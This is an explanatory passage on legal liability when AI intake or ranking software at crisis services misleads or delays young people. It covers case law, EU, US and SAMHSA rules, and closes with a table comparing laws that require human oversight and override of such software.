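In Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, though a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage, and the Supreme Court held the hospital trust responsible for the misleading information. A crisis service may likewise be liable if its automatic greeting or AI intake system gives a badly wrong estimate of the wait and a young person leaves because of it and is harmed.

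A claim about ranking would often fail on causation, because the family would have to show that the software should have flagged the girl and that an earlier answer would probably have changed the outcome.

New EU rules may ease part of that burden. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume the product was defective. The rules cover products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A charity that licenses its software could therefore fall under them more easily than one that only uses its own.

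In the US, the federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally protects volunteers for non-profit organisations from liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence or recklessness. It does not limit the organisation's own liability. A volunteer who reached a young person late because of the software's ranking would therefore rarely have to pay damages personally.

Fear of liability also affects escalation. The Athena Forum's *SAMHSA releases publication "988 & 911"* reports that SAMHSA published a guide in 2026 on how 988 and the 911 emergency line can work together, after concerns about legal risk had slowed progress in some regions. The guide aims to clarify each service's role so that mental health specialists, instead of the police, can respond to more crises. It is much more relevant to what happens after staff recognise a danger than to the order in which they answer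 contacts.

### The main rules compared

The AI Act rows assume that the Act classes the software as high-risk, except for the row on disclosure.

| Rule | Who it binds | What a person must be able to do | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers | Staff must be able to understand, override and stop the software | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | Staff must have the training, authority and support to oversee it | Same dates |
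| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and private providers of public services | No specific power, but the assessment must describe human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI that talks to people | Users must be able to tell that they are talking to AI | 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations making significant, solely automated decisions in the EU | Staff must normally be able to review and change a decision | 25 May 2018 |
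| UK rules replacing Article 22 | The same organisations in the UK | Staff must be able to intervene when someone contests a decision | 5 February 2026 |
| Quebec's rule on automated decisions | Organisations operating in Quebec | Staff must be able to hear the person and review the decision | 22 September 2023 |
| Illinois's law on AI in therapy | Licensed professionals, and anyone offering therapy | Professionals must make the therapeutic decisions and approve AI treatment plans | August 2025 |
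| 988 funding conditions | The 988 administrator | No power to override; SAMHSA must approve any use of AI | Expected start 15 May 2026 |
| New Zealand's code of patients' rights | Health and disability services | No power specific to AI; patients can complain to the Commissioner | 1 July 1996 |
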